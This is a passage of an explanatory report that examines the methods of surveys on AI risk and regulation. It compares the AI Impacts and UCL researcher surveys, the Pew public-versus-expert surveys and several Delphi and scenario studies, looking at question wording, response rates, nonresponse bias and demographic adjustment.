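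The two ratings sometimes differed widely. Controlling access to models and hardening their interfaces scored 4.75 out of 5 for importance but only 2.75 for progress at that budget. Asking only whether companies *should* secure their models would not have revealed this difference.

This level of detail left very few answers per area. Only four people rated access control. The top-ranked area, how new abilities emerge as models grow, was rated by three people, who all gave it a perfect score for importance. O'Brien and colleagues ranked areas by multiplying the two averages, so if one of those three had given it a 3 instead of a 5, it would have dropped from first place to sixth. Respondents also chose which fields to rate and may have favored their own. Detecting hidden abilities in models had the most raters, 16, and came sixth, a result that is probably more reliable than the first-place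 ranking.

Other researchers have used the Delphi method, in which experts answer a questionnaire, see one another's anonymous answers and reasons, and then answer again. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* applied it to 272 experts in late 2025 and asked how likely each of 24 risks was to cause a catastrophe within five years, such as more than a million deaths. The experts put 18 of the risks above 10% if companies and governments carried on as before. If companies and governments adopted "pragmatic mitigations", the experts put five above 10% and all 24 above 5%. They therefore expected safety measures to help but not to be enough, a view that GovAI's agreement scale could not record. But they judged the mitigations as a package, so the figures don't show which ones would reduce the risks, and the word "pragmatic" may have led the experts to expect success.

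Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026), in *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, addressed a question closer to the choice legislators face. They ran a Delphi study with 24 American experts to identify the most promising legal and policy measures for making AI catastrophes less likely.

Researchers can also use a Delphi study to find disagreement. For *Governing rapid technological change* (2025), researchers questioned 29 European AI experts in mid-2024 and used the first of two rounds to find the issues that divided the experts most. In many of the questions, respondents ranked issues by importance, so they could not put everything first. Few of the experts came from industry, which was the largest group in GovAI's sample.

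Ranking can expose differences even among people who think all the options would work. *Experts Disagree on How to Fight AI Disinformation* (2026) reports a survey of 54 experts, mostly in Europe and North America, that included forced-choice rankings of countermeasures. The experts' rankings differed, which the study attributes to their priorities rather than to disagreement about which measures are effective. If they had only been able to agree or disagree with each measure, they might well have produced another near-consensus.

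## Two surveys of AI researchers with different headlines

GovAI picked its specialists by hand. For two of the largest surveys of AI researchers, the organizers instead collected names from published AI papers and wrote to as many of those people as they could reach. The research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people in October 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports that the median respondent saw a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something comparable. University College London (UCL) ran its survey in the summer of 2024 and analyzed 4,260 responses. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 3% were most worried about existential risk, the danger that advanced AI causes a catastrophe on that scale.

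Both surveys are too old to show what researchers think now. They are still a good exercise in reading expert surveys, because their headlines seem to contradict each other although the researchers' answers do not.

### A probability and a worry

AI Impacts asked respondents how likely progress in AI was to wipe out humanity or leave it in a "similarly permanent and severe" state of disempowerment. UCL asked respondents, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and had them answer in their own words.

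Neither survey's figure can be worked out from the other's, because the probability a researcher gives to extinction doesn't determine what worries her most. A researcher who puts extinction at 5% and is almost certain that faked videos will mislead voters at the next election would probably type "fake videos" into UCL's answer box. If every researcher thought as she does, AI Impacts would report a median of 5% and UCL would report that nobody was most worried about existential risk. A researcher could also think extinction very unlikely and still worry about it more than anything else.

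UCL asked an open question, which respondents answered in their own words. Open questions show what comes to mind without prompting and miss concerns that people have but don't think of at the time. Here a concern also had to rank above all the others to be counted. AI Impacts used a closed question, showing 1,345 of its respondents 11 scenarios and asking how much concern each deserved over the next 30 years. For the spread of false information, 86% said "substantial" or "extreme", whereas misinformation came up 8.8% of the time in UCL's open answers. Low figures in the open answers, such as the 8.8% for misinformation and the 3% for existential risk, are therefore weak evidence that researchers were unconcerned.

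Where the two surveys asked more similar questions, their results were closer, and with a different headline the AI Impacts survey could have sounded much like UCL's. Both gave respondents a closed list of harms, and disinformation was in the top three on each. On AI Impacts' list, a powerful AI system causing a catastrophe because its goals were set wrongly came only seventh out of 11. In UCL's survey, 87% thought that AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks. In AI Impacts', 68% thought good outcomes from very advanced AI more likely than bad ones, and 55% attributed people's concerns about future AI risks "almost entirely" or "to a large extent" to misunderstandings of AI research.

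A question about researchers' worries can't show what they expect AI to become, so O'Donovan and colleagues go too far when they take the answers as a sign that researchers tend to see AI as "normal technology" rather than as potential superintelligence. In the same survey, 51% of respondents agreed that artificial general intelligence is inevitable and 24% disagreed, although UCL didn't define the term, so some respondents may have had something modest in mind.

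### How UCL sorted the answers

Researchers must code typed answers, or sort them into categories, before they can report percentages. Of the 4,260 people in UCL's analysis, 3,718 wrote something. One researcher sorted a tenth of the answers into 65 categories, which the team discussed and refined to 51. Each answer could receive up to three codes. The published shares add up to about 137%, so the average answer had roughly 1.4 codes, even though the question asked for one thing.

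Several of the codes cover fears about advanced AI:

| Code | What it covers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment and control | Whether AI follows human values and stays under human control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | Catastrophic or irreversible harm from advanced AI | 3.4% |
| Advanced AI | Superintelligent or sentient systems | 2.0% |
| Safety | Unspecified fears that AI is unsafe | 1.6% |
| Disempowerment | Loss of human agency or meaning through automation | 1.0% |

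The 3% headline figure comes from the second row alone. AI Impacts' question covered disempowerment as well as extinction, and many people who worry about extinction expect it to come from AI that humans can't control. Existential risk, alignment and disempowerment add up to 8.4%. The paper doesn't say how often these codes overlapped, so the combined share could be as low as 4.0% if the same answers mostly received all three. At 8.4%, the combined category would rank fourth, behind malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%) and misinformation (8.8%). All five rows together could reach 12.0%, which would rank first.

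That ranking would be no fairer than UCL's, though, because other codes could be merged too. Malicious use and misuse together might reach 20.5%. Not everyone under "alignment and control" had extinction in mind. One respondent worried about AI making "increasingly high-stakes decisions" without anyone knowing whether it was aligned with human interests, which could equally describe decisions about mortgages or weapons. Some fears of mass death may also fall under other codes. For example, a fear of terrorists using AI to design a virus would probably be coded as malicious use.

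Some boundaries between codes are also unclear. UCL defined misuse as incorrect or inappropriate use and malicious use as intentional harm, but its printed example of misuse is a worry about a powerful tool "in the wrong hands", which sounds malicious. Researchers usually guard against this problem by having two people code the same answers separately and reporting how often they agree, but O'Donovan and colleagues report no such check.

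Between about 3% and 12% of respondents gave an answer about advanced AI going badly wrong, depending on how the codes are grouped, so none of this supports the idea that most researchers are very worried about extinction.

### Who received an invitation

AI Impacts' sampling frame was everyone who had published in 2022 at any of six leading venues (five conferences and one journal). The team collected about 21,800 names and found email addresses for 20,066.

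UCL drew its sample from arXiv, a website where researchers post papers, often before peer review. Its team took papers posted in four AI-related categories between January 2020 and February 2024, identified 165,226 authors, and emailed a random 99,516 of them. This sampling frame is wider than AI Impacts', since it includes scientists from other fields who apply AI tools and social scientists who study AI. Three quarters of UCL's respondents said their job mostly involved AI. A biologist who uses image recognition to count cells could easily have been on UCL's list but is less likely to have been on AI Impacts'. If such people worry less about extinction than the people who design new models, the two surveys' results would have differed somewhat even with identical questions.

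The surveys also differed in whether they paid people to take part. AI Impacts first offered $50 to 5% of its list and nothing to another 5%. The group offered money responded at a substantially higher rate, so AI Impacts extended the offer to everyone. Its questionnaire took a median of about 16 minutes. UCL paid nothing. An unpaid survey depends more on people's interest in the subject, because payment gives those who don't care about it a reason to take part. O'Donovan and colleagues acknowledge that people willing to answer questions like theirs are unlikely to be perfectly representative.

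AI Impacts avoided mentioning risk in its invitation, describing the topic as "the future of AI progress". Recipients could still have guessed that the survey covered risk, because the emails named some of the researchers and their affiliations and linked to earlier, widely publicized surveys in the series. The UCL paper does not describe what was in its invitation.

### Three response rates for one survey

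O'Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6% for the UCL survey, counting everyone who started the questionnaire. The rate falls to 5.3% for those who completed it and 4% for those included in the final analysis. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, a defense of the 2023 AI Impacts survey by its lead researcher, Katja Grace, uses the 4% figure and contrasts it with AI Impacts' 15%.

| Stage | AI Impacts, 2023 | Share of invitations | UCL, 2024 | Share of invitations |
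|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invitations sent | 20,066 | 100% | 99,516 | 100% |
| Opened or started | 3,270 | 16.3% | 7,595 | 7.6% |
| Finished | 2,650 | 13.2% | 5,318 | 5.3% |
| Included in the analysis | 2,778 | 13.8% | 4,260 | 4.3% |
| Answered the headline question | 2,637 | 13.1% | 3,718 | 3.7% |

AI Impacts' 15% response rate excludes 1,607 emails that bounced. The UCL survey doesn't report bounces, but it probably had more, because some of the papers it took addresses from were four years old and academics change jobs. If a fifth of its emails had bounced, its response rate would rise from 4.3% to 5.4%, still well under half of AI Impacts' rate.

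The response rates in the last row matter most for judging the two headlines. UCL's 3% figure is based on responses from fewer than one in 25 of the people it invited, and AI Impacts' 5% figure on responses from about one in eight.

The FAQ also criticises UCL for excluding 20% of completed questionnaires and for choosing its population in a way that was "not transparent". The second criticism was of a 2025 report on the survey and largely no longer applies, because the 2026 paper describes the sampling frame. On the exclusions, UCL says it kept only completed questionnaires from people who had ticked "yes" on a consent form, but it does not explain why 1,058 people would have finished the survey without valid consent.

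### How far the missing answers could move the results

Suppose that a share *r* of those invited reply and a share *p* of the replies express some view. At one extreme, none of the people who stayed silent hold it, and at the other, all of them do:

$$r\,p \;\le\; \text{share among everyone invited} \;\le\; r\,p + (1-r)$$

About 40% of AI Impacts' respondents gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 10% chance (between 38% and 51%, depending on the question). The response rate was 15%, so the share among everyone invited could be as low as 6% (0.15 × 0.40) if none of the nonrespondents would have given that answer, or as high as 91% (6% plus 85%) if all of them would have. The ordinary margin of error for 2,778 people is less than two points either way. For UCL's 3.4%, the bounds are 0.1% and 96%. A median has no useful bounds when fewer than half of the people reply, because the missing answers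 could put it anywhere.

These bounds assume nothing about who replies, and so they allow absurd cases, such as every silent researcher being terrified. A more useful calculation asks how strong the selection would have to be. If people who hold a view are *k* times as likely to reply as people who don't, then

$$\text{true share} = \frac{p}{p + k\,(1-p)}$$

| Holders of the view are… | AI Impacts: at least a 10% chance of extremely bad outcomes | UCL: existential risk as a worry |
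|---|---|---|
| Three times as likely to reply | 18% | 1.2% |
| Twice as likely | 25% | 1.7% |
| Equally likely | 40% | 3.4% |
| Half as likely | 57% | 6.6% |
| One third as likely | 67% | 9.6% |

UCL's main result holds up well against nonresponse bias. Even if researchers preoccupied with extinction had been only a third as likely as others to answer the survey, fewer than one in ten researchers overall would have named it.

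AI Impacts' median is sensitive to differences in response rates. On the question that all respondents received, 58% gave extremely bad outcomes a chance of at least 5%. If those people were 1.4 times as likely to reply as the rest, the true share would be just under half, and the median would drop below 5%. If they were twice as likely to reply, 41% of all researchers would still give a chance of at least 5%. The median could therefore be wrong even if the broader finding, that a large minority or more saw a real risk, is true.

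### Is there evidence that the bias is small?

AI Impacts points first to its low dropout rate. About 95% of those who answered anything reached the end, and on average 96% of the people who saw each ordinary question answered it. Grace argues that if researchers shunned surveys about extinction, many would have left when the subject came up. But anyone who had started the 16-minute survey stood to lose $50 by quitting, which weakens the argument. The dropout rate is also little evidence about people who never opened the link. Another 492 people opened the survey and left without answering. If all of them had been unconcerned and had stayed, the 40% would have fallen to 34%.

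It is very unlikely that safety campaigners flooded the survey and produced the headline. The best evidence is how much thought respondents had given the issue. Only 10.3% said they had thought "a great deal" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Those who had thought about it little or very little still gave a median probability of 5% to extinction or severe disempowerment, compared with 9% among those who had thought about it a lot.

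It does not rule out every kind of selection. A researcher who thinks talk of extinction is silly may delete the email on recognizing AI Impacts' name. Grace gives a little evidence on this from the following year's survey, in which people who declined could say why. Only 12 did, and two of them said they declined partly to prevent the consequences they expected from such research.

The evidence AI Impacts offers as reassurance about who replied is also a reason to doubt how much the replies meant. If people who had hardly considered the question gave the same 5% as everyone else, many of them must have come up with a number on the spot. Survey researchers call such answers non-attitudes.

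AI Impacts looked up public information on 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. Industry researchers were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women 66% as common. Neither gap can have shifted the median much, because industry and academic researchers both had a median of 5% and women made up only about a tenth of the people on the list. People in Asia replied a little less often than others, and respondents with undergraduate degrees from Asia gave a higher median, 10%, so correcting for region would if anything raise the result. As with weighting in public polls, respondents and non-respondents matched on job, sex and region could still differ in opinion. UCL reports no comparable check.

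Surveys by other teams are a rough cross-check. Grace and colleagues note that the 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues included AI Impacts' question about the long-run effects of advanced AI, and the median probability given to "extremely bad" was 2%. In a 2022 survey of 327 language-technology researchers, 36% thought it plausible that AI decisions could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. These surveys also had low response rates, so they could share a bias, but they suggest that concern among a substantial minority was not limited to AI Impacts' mailing list.

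O'Donovan and colleagues criticize AI Impacts mainly on other grounds. They object to treating researchers as having privileged knowledge of the future. AI Impacts accepts part of this objection, warning that its respondents are experts in AI and not in forecasting. O'Donovan and colleagues also argue that asking for probabilities hides the diversity and uncertainty of opinion. That seems overstated, since the AI Impacts paper shows the spread of individual answers at length, and 64% of respondents gave some probability to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes. Finally, they note that the organization behind the survey focuses on existential risk, but the UCL team also has a position, having called the risks that AI safety researchers prioritize "speculative". Readers can check the wording and counts in both surveys, which protects against bias better than a neutral sponsor would.

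### Does 5% mean one in twenty?

AI Impacts asked respondents when they expected "high-level machine intelligence", the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. To test how much the form of the question matters, it asked a random half how many years it would take for the probability to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. It asked the other half for the probability that it would happen within 10, 20 and 40 years.

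The first group put the chance at 50% within 17 years, and the second within 34. Respondents were assigned to the groups at random, so the question format must have caused nearly all of the difference. To be consistent with these forecasts, the first group would have to say that such machines will probably exist within 20 years, and the second that they probably won't. AI Impacts combined the two forecasts into its headline date of 2047, which was then 24 years away.

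Wording had an even larger effect than format. The 50% date was 2047 when AI Impacts asked about automating all *tasks* and 2116 when it asked about automating all *occupations*. The questions leading up to the two items also differed, so the change in wording may not account for the whole 69-year gap.

AI Impacts also wrote three versions of the extinction question and assigned them at random. The median answer was 5% for both the basic version and one limited to the next 100 years. It was 10% for the third version, about extinction caused by "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". This is illogical, because losing control is only one way AI could cause extinction. But the effect is smaller than a doubling suggests. People tend to answer in round numbers, so the median can jump from 5% to 10% if only a few answers differ. The share of respondents who answered at least 10%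 was 47% for the basic version and 51% for the one about control, a difference that could be due to chance.

On the basic extinction question, the mean was 16.2%, three times the median, because some respondents gave very high numbers. When respondents had to divide 100% among five outcomes ranging from "extremely good" to "extremely bad", the mean for the worst outcome was only 9%. The extinction question didn't require respondents to assign probabilities to other outcomes.

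The most extreme format effect comes from a 2023 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, described in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel”*. The institute asked people for the chance of human extinction by 2100. When they answered in percentages, the median was 5%. When they answered in the form "1 in X", after seeing the odds of some rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, the median was 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times smaller.

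AI Impacts offers several replies. Someone who believed the chance was one in a million and felt obliged to type a whole number would type 0 or 1, not 5. Many respondents gave 10% or more, and it is hard to believe that they all meant a tiny chance. Researchers who had thought more about the subject, and so had presumably seen more examples of rare events, did not give lower numbers. Grace also points out that the result had been seen only once, in a group of college graduates from the general public, and that nobody knows which format produces more accurate answers.

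The last point is the strongest. The institute changed both the number format and the examples at once, and a list of very rare events may lower answers just as a percentage scale raises them. Someone who helped write a later report by the institute similarly replied to the post that the result reflects a problem with measuring very low probabilities rather than with wording in general. Grace's argument about typing 0 or 1 is less convincing because it depends on people already having a probability in mind and only needing to translate it. The institute's result suggests that many people form a probability only when asked, based on whatever the question provides.

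AI researchers work with probabilities and may be less easily swayed. Still, the 5% is best read as "unlikely, but too likely to ignore", and it shouldn't be used in a cost-benefit calculation as if it were a measured frequency. Comparisons with other surveys also need care. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* asked an audience at Harvard nearly the same question before a talk, but gave them ranges to tick instead of a blank box. The median answer was in the 40–60% range. The audience was presumably interested in the subject and answered more than two years after the researchers, so it is unclear how much of the gap is due to the ranges.

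### Newer surveys of researchers

AI Impacts ran its survey again in 2024. Its December 2024 report covered how to analyze the forecasts it already had (AI Impacts, 2024). In July 2025, Grace told AlexChalk (2025), in *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, that the 2024 results should be out soon. AI Impacts' FAQ still lists them as "coming soon".

A more recent survey suggests greater unease among AI researchers. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of those questioned favored slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. In 2023, AI Impacts asked researchers what pace of global AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. A slower pace was chosen by 35%, the current pace by 27% and a faster one by 39%.

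Researchers may well have changed their minds in the three years between the surveys, but comparing the two results cannot show by how much. AI Impacts asked about AI progress as a whole and gave five options for its speed, none of which was a halt. Someone could want the most advanced systems delayed and still want the rest of AI to progress faster.

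## Comparing the public with experts: the Pew surveys of 2024

A survey of AI researchers alone can't show whether their views differ from the public's. Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025) compares the answers of 5,410 US adults and 1,013 AI experts to largely the same questions. Pew collected the answers between August and October 2024, so the percentages are dated, but the design is still worth studying because people often cite the results as proof of a wide gap between experts and the public.

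### How Pew found the two groups

The adults belonged to Pew's American Trends Panel, which Pew now recruits by writing to randomly chosen addresses. Of the members invited, 91% replied, but the cumulative response rate is 3% when counting everyone who declined to join the panel or later dropped out. Pew weighted the answers by age, gender, education, race, party and frequency of internet use, among other things. The answers can be treated as representative of US adults, with the usual caveats about nonresponse.

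The experts were harder to find because there is "no definitive source of who is an AI expert", as the Pew researcher Giancarlo Pasquini says in *What Do You Think About AI?*, published in Communications of the ACM. Pew listed the authors and speakers at 21 AI conferences held in 2023 and 2024, ranging from NeurIPS, a very large machine-learning conference, to ethics meetings and business events such as the AI in Finance Summit. After removing people outside the United States, it had 8,377 names and found email addresses for 7,933 of them.

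Few people answered the first invitations, so Pew waited for the academic year to begin, rewrote the invitation to emphasize the topic and added a $25 gift card. The final response rate was 12%. Emphasizing the topic may have attracted people with stronger views about AI, though Pew did not test this.

Pew did not weight the experts' answers and states that they represent only the experts who responded. It still reports a margin of error of ±3.1 points, the standard figure for a random sample of 1,013. But Pew tried to invite everyone on its list instead of drawing a random sample, so the main doubt is whether the 12% who responded resembled the rest, which the margin of error doesn't measure.

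Of the experts who answered, 66% worked at a college or university and 21% at a private company. Forty percent were students, and the same share were under 30. The results for "AI experts" therefore mostly reflect the views of academics, many of them early in their careers.

### Far apart on benefits, close on regulation

| | US adults | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI will have a positive effect on the US over the next 20 years | 17% | 56% |
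| AI will have a negative effect | 35% | 15% |
| More excited than concerned about AI in daily life | 11% | 47% |
| More concerned than excited | 51% | 15% |
| Equally concerned and excited | 38% | 38% |
| Extremely or very concerned about job loss | 56% | 25% |
| Extremely or very concerned about inaccurate information | 66% | 70% |
| Extremely or very concerned about biased decisions | 55% | 55% |
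| More concerned that the government will not go far enough in regulating AI | 58% | 56% |
| More concerned that it will go too far | 21% | 28% |

The public and the experts were 39 points apart on whether AI would be good for the country but only two points apart on whether regulation would not go far enough. These results are compatible, because someone can expect AI to improve medicine greatly and still want a regulator to check its diagnoses. The experts were also about as worried as the public about inaccurate information and bias, which rules could plausibly reduce. They worried much less about jobs, which probably helps explain why they expected AI to do more good overall.

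The question about regulation asks whether people worry more about too much regulation or too little, so the answer depends on what they expect the government to do. In the same surveys, 62% of the public and 53% of the experts had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively. A professor who wants one modest disclosure rule but expects Congress to pass nothing would give the same answer as a retired teacher who wants every model licensed. The near-match between 58% and 56% shows that similar shares of the two groups worried more about too little regulation, but not that the groups wanted the same amount.

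### What "not sure" does to the gap

The public chose "not sure" more often than experts did on most questions that offered it, so part of a gap between the two groups can reflect a difference in how many people had an opinion. The table shows the results with and without the "not sure" answers.

| | Not sure: public, experts | All respondents: public, experts | Excluding "not sure": public, experts |
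|---|---|---|---|
| AI will be good for the US | 16%, 6% | 17%, 56% | 20%, 60% |
| AI will benefit them personally | 33%, 9% | 24%, 76% | 36%, 84% |
| AI will have a negative effect on elections | 23%, 9% | 50%, 61% | 65%, 67% |
| Regulation will not go far enough | 21%, 16% | 58%, 56% | 73%, 67% |

The large gaps on benefits hardly change. On elections, however, the experts' apparent extra pessimism almost vanishes, from 11 points to two. On regulation the gap grows from two points to about seven, with the public more worried about weak rules. (The text of Pew's report gives the "not sure" shares on regulation the wrong way round. The figures here come from its full table of results.)

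O'Donovan and colleagues found the same problem when they compared their survey of AI researchers with a British poll. Among university researchers, 47% thought AI companies should need explicit permission to train models on someone's text or images, compared with 37% of the British public. But 25% of the public answered "don't know", compared with 5% of the researchers. Without those answers, both figures are about 49%.

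Excluding unsure respondents assumes that they would have divided like everyone else if they had to choose, so it isn't automatically more accurate. Many may have had no view. The safest practice is to publish the results both with and without them, and to be wary of any gap that appears in only one version.

### The same words, different pictures

Pew's questionnaire for the public began by describing AI as designed to learn tasks that humans typically do, such as recognizing speech or pictures. The published questionnaire for experts has no such definition. The two groups may therefore have had different things in mind, though the omission seems sensible because machine-learning researchers hardly need a definition. Nearly all the experts (98%) had used a chatbot, compared with a third of the public. In a British survey described by Communications of the ACM, 61% of adults had heard of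 large language models, the technology behind chatbots, but only 18% knew that AI could help decide who receives welfare benefits.

Pew asked the experts how often people in the United States interact with AI, but asked the public how often they themselves do. Among the experts, 79% answered at least several times a day, compared with 27% of the public. Experts probably count more things as AI, such as spam filters and the software that orders a social media feed, but the gap doesn't measure that difference alone because the questions differed. An adult who rarely goes online could correctly answer "less often" while agreeing with the experts about everybody else.

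The answers about trucking are a better clue. A third of the public expected AI to reduce the number of jobs for truck drivers, compared with 62% of the experts. The experts were also much more likely to think that today's AI drives better than people who drive for a living (51% against 19%). Many members of the public may not have been thinking of self-driving vehicles when they answered questions about AI, or they may have known about them and been unimpressed.

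The word "regulation" is just as open to interpretation, since the question named no rule, agency or type of AI. One person might have been thinking of faked videos and another of tests for models that could help build weapons. Pew also surveyed the public earlier, in mid-August 2024, and sent most of its invitations to experts on 3 October, four days after Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047. Some experts may have had the veto in mind when they judged whether regulation would go far enough, although the question concerned the federal government.

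O'Donovan and colleagues warn that researchers are likely to understand such terms more technically than the public does. Pew could have reduced the problem by describing the same rule to both groups, such as a law requiring outside tests before a company releases a powerful model. Formal tests can also check whether two groups' answers are comparable, but they require several related questions on the same attitude.

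### Expertise or demographics?

Three quarters of Pew's experts were men, half were Asian and 86% had a postgraduate degree. Men, Asian adults and young people in the general public were more positive about AI than average, so the experts might have been more optimistic than the public even if studying AI did not change anyone's opinion.

Standardization is a simple way to check. It recalculates one group's result as if that group had the other's demographic mix:

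$$\text{standardized share} = \sum_g w_g\,y_g$$

Here *y* is the share of each subgroup *g* in the first group who hold the view, and *w* is that subgroup's share of the second group. In the public, 22% of men and 12% of women expected AI to be good for the country. Among the experts who reported being either a man or a woman, 78% were men. If the public had the same share of men, its figure would be 0.78 × 22 + 0.22 × 12, or about 20%. The table applies the same method to Pew's other published breakdowns. The results for age are approximate because Pew used different age bands for the two groups.

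| | AI will be good for the US | More excited than concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Public, as reported | 17% | 11% |
| Public with the experts' gender mix | 20% | 13% |
| Public with the experts' age mix | 18% | 15% |
| Public with the experts' racial and ethnic mix | 24% | 18% |
| Experts, as reported | 56% | 47% |

Race and ethnicity make the largest difference, because 31% of Asian adults expected a positive effect, about twice the share of White adults. Pew's figures for Asian adults cover only English speakers. Adding up all three adjustments would bring the public's figures to roughly 28% on the first question and 24% on the second, about half the experts' figures. These estimates are rough because the traits overlap and Pew did not publish results for combinations such as young Asian men.

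Gender matters more when the experts are adjusted instead. Among them, 63% of men and 36% of women expected AI to be good for the country. If the sample had equal numbers of men and women, the experts' overall figure would fall from 56% to about 50%. Female experts were still more optimistic than men in the general public. But because male and female experts differ so much, an expert survey's results depend noticeably on the share of women in its sample.

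Education is harder to rule out because Pew's report doesn't break down the public's answers by education level. About one in seven American adults has a postgraduate degree. If education alone explained the gap, 56% of them would expect a positive effect, compared with only about 10% of other adults. The differences Pew does report within the public are all much smaller. The role of income is even less clear, since the report doesn't give income for either group, and a doctoral student may have a low income now but expect a high salary later.

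Three quarters of the experts thought AI would benefit them, which is unsurprising because their careers depend on it. People who dislike AI are also less likely to choose a career in it. Adjusting for age or gender can't separate these influences from the effect of knowledge, so any remaining gap between experts and the public can't be attributed to expertise alone.

For some purposes no adjustment is needed. A minister who wants to know whether the people building AI share the public's hopes should look at the raw 39-point gap, because the field consists largely of men with advanced degrees. The adjusted figures are needed to assess the claim that the public would become more optimistic if it understood AI better.

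### Scientists who see both high risks and high benefits

Pew's question on excitement and concern has a weakness that its matching 38% figures illustrate. "Equally concerned and excited" fits a person who feels both strongly as well as one who feels little of either. *AI scientists' and lay publics' views of AI's social impacts*, by Bao, Calice and Brossard (2025), separates these people. The study used latent profile analysis, a statistical method that sorts respondents into groups with similar patterns of answers, and its results appear in O’Donovan and colleagues:

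| Profile | AI scientists | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Ambivalent (high risks and high benefits) | 40.9% | 21.2% |
| Positive | 20.6% | 4.4% |
| Skeptical | 9.5% | 25.3% |
| Ambiguous | 28.8% | 45.9% |
| Indifferent | 0.2% | 3.1% |

The profiles can be regrouped by perceived risk and benefit if "skeptical" means high risks and low benefits, as the name suggests, and if the "positive" group saw high benefits. On these assumptions, about 50% of the scientists and 47% of the public saw high risks, while 62% of the scientists and 26% of the public saw high benefits. This is close to Pew's pattern, and it suggests why many experts could be hopeful about AI and still want more regulation.

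The study surveyed 2,352 scientists, about 8% of those contacted, so nonresponse could have affected the reported percentages. *Scientists’ Perspectives on the Social Impacts and Regulations of Artificial Intelligence*, a doctoral dissertation by Bao (2022), covered similar topics in July 2022, so the study's data may also predate ChatGPT.

O'Donovan and colleagues found a comparable split between AI researchers and the British public. Fewer than 1% of the researchers thought AI could have no positive impact on people's lives, compared with 36% of the public. Yet both groups chose disinformation, use of data without consent, and cybercrime from a list as the three main harms. The researchers worked in 92 countries while the public survey covered Britain, but researchers based in Britain gave much the same answers as the others.

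### Seventy-one scenarios and two formulas

*Charting the AI perception gap* (2026), a German study in the journal *AI & Society*, asked about specific developments instead of AI in general. The data are from early 2023, according to Petrova's *Experts and the public have radically different visions of an automated future* (2026). An earlier version of the paper, *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024), describes the method. The researchers wrote 71 short scenarios for the next ten years, from AI driving cars to AI destroying humanity. Each of 1,100 German adults and 119 academics rated 15 randomly chosen scenarios for likelihood, risk, benefit and overall value.

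The researchers recruited the academics through their own contacts, published email addresses and recommendations. The academics answered in English and the public in German, so the two groups read different words for "risk". Only 57 of the 119 academics described themselves as experts or recognized authorities, while the rest chose "well-informed" or "basic knowledge".

On a scale from −1 to +1, the academics gave the scenarios an average benefit of 0.15 and the public −0.05. The academics also rated risk lower (0.19 against 0.35) and overall value higher (−0.04 against −0.20). These differences are statistically clear but small, with group membership accounting for about 6% of the variation in ratings. The two groups ranked the scenarios in much the same order of value (a correlation of 0.86).

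Brauner and colleagues argue that the groups also weigh risks and benefits differently. They fitted an equation to each group that predicts people's value ratings from their risk and benefit ratings:

$$\text{academics:}\quad \text{value} = -0.10 - 0.20\,\text{risk} + 0.62\,\text{benefit}$$

$$\text{public:}\quad \text{value} = -0.04 - 0.36\,\text{risk} + 0.70\,\text{benefit}$$

Benefit counts about three times as much as risk in the academics' value ratings and twice as much in the public's. The public gave lower value ratings on average because it saw more risk and less benefit in the scenarios, not because it weighted the two differently. Putting the public's average ratings (risk 0.35, benefit −0.05) into the academics' equation gives −0.20, the same value that the public's own equation gives.

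Brauner and colleagues also conclude that the academics' judgments were more "nuanced", because the academics' average ratings varied more from one scenario to the next. Part of that difference may be due to chance, since only about 25 academics rated each scenario, compared with about 230 members of the public, and averages of small groups vary more. Careless answers could also have pulled the public's averages toward the middle. The public rated the value of AI destroying humanity at only −0.43, where −1 is the worst possible score. The researchers had already removed people who failed an attention check, so perhaps some of the others instead did not take the scenario literally.

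### How the choice of experts changes the gap

In Anthropic's October 2026 comparison, 91% of its staff and 39% of US adults expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, a bigger gap than Pew found. The two groups largely agreed on what AI could already do, so they differed mainly on how fast it would improve. The staff chose to work at an AI company and may profit if it succeeds.

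The 52-point gap also means something different from Pew's 39-point gap, because Anthropic asked what AI will be able to do and Pew asked whether its effects will be good. Someone who expects a Nobel-level discovery soon might want development to slow down for that reason. People can check the answer to Anthropic's question in 2030, if they agree on what counts as "Nobel-level", but the answer to Pew's will always depend partly on values.

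The gap can reverse with a different group of experts. Imagining the Digital Future, a research center at Elon University, compared the public with a group of technology experts and found the experts more pessimistic on several subjects. Seventy percent of the experts expected AI's effect on wealth inequality to be more negative than positive, compared with 37% of the public. For privacy, the figures were 79% and 66%. Among the topics on both groups' lists of main concerns, employment was the only one that worried the experts less than the public (43% against 55%).

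Because these studies asked different questions, their results cannot show how much of the variation comes from the choice of experts. Pew gave its academics and company employees the same questionnaire, so its data can be used to measure this. Sixty percent of those at universities had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those at private companies. The overall figure for experts was 55%, close to the public's 59%. If the numbers of academics and company employees in Pew's sample had been swapped, the experts' figure would have been about 46%, and the gap with the public would have been about 13 points instead of four.

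## Testing hypotheses: what predicts support for AI regulation

Pew's surveys show that attitudes to AI differ between groups, but not why some people support regulation and others don't. Researchers look for an explanation by deriving predictions from a theory and testing them against survey answers. O'Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues (2023) did this in *What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?*, surveying 3,524 US adults and 425 technology workers in April and May 2021. That was before ChatGPT's release, so the study is now useful mainly for its method.

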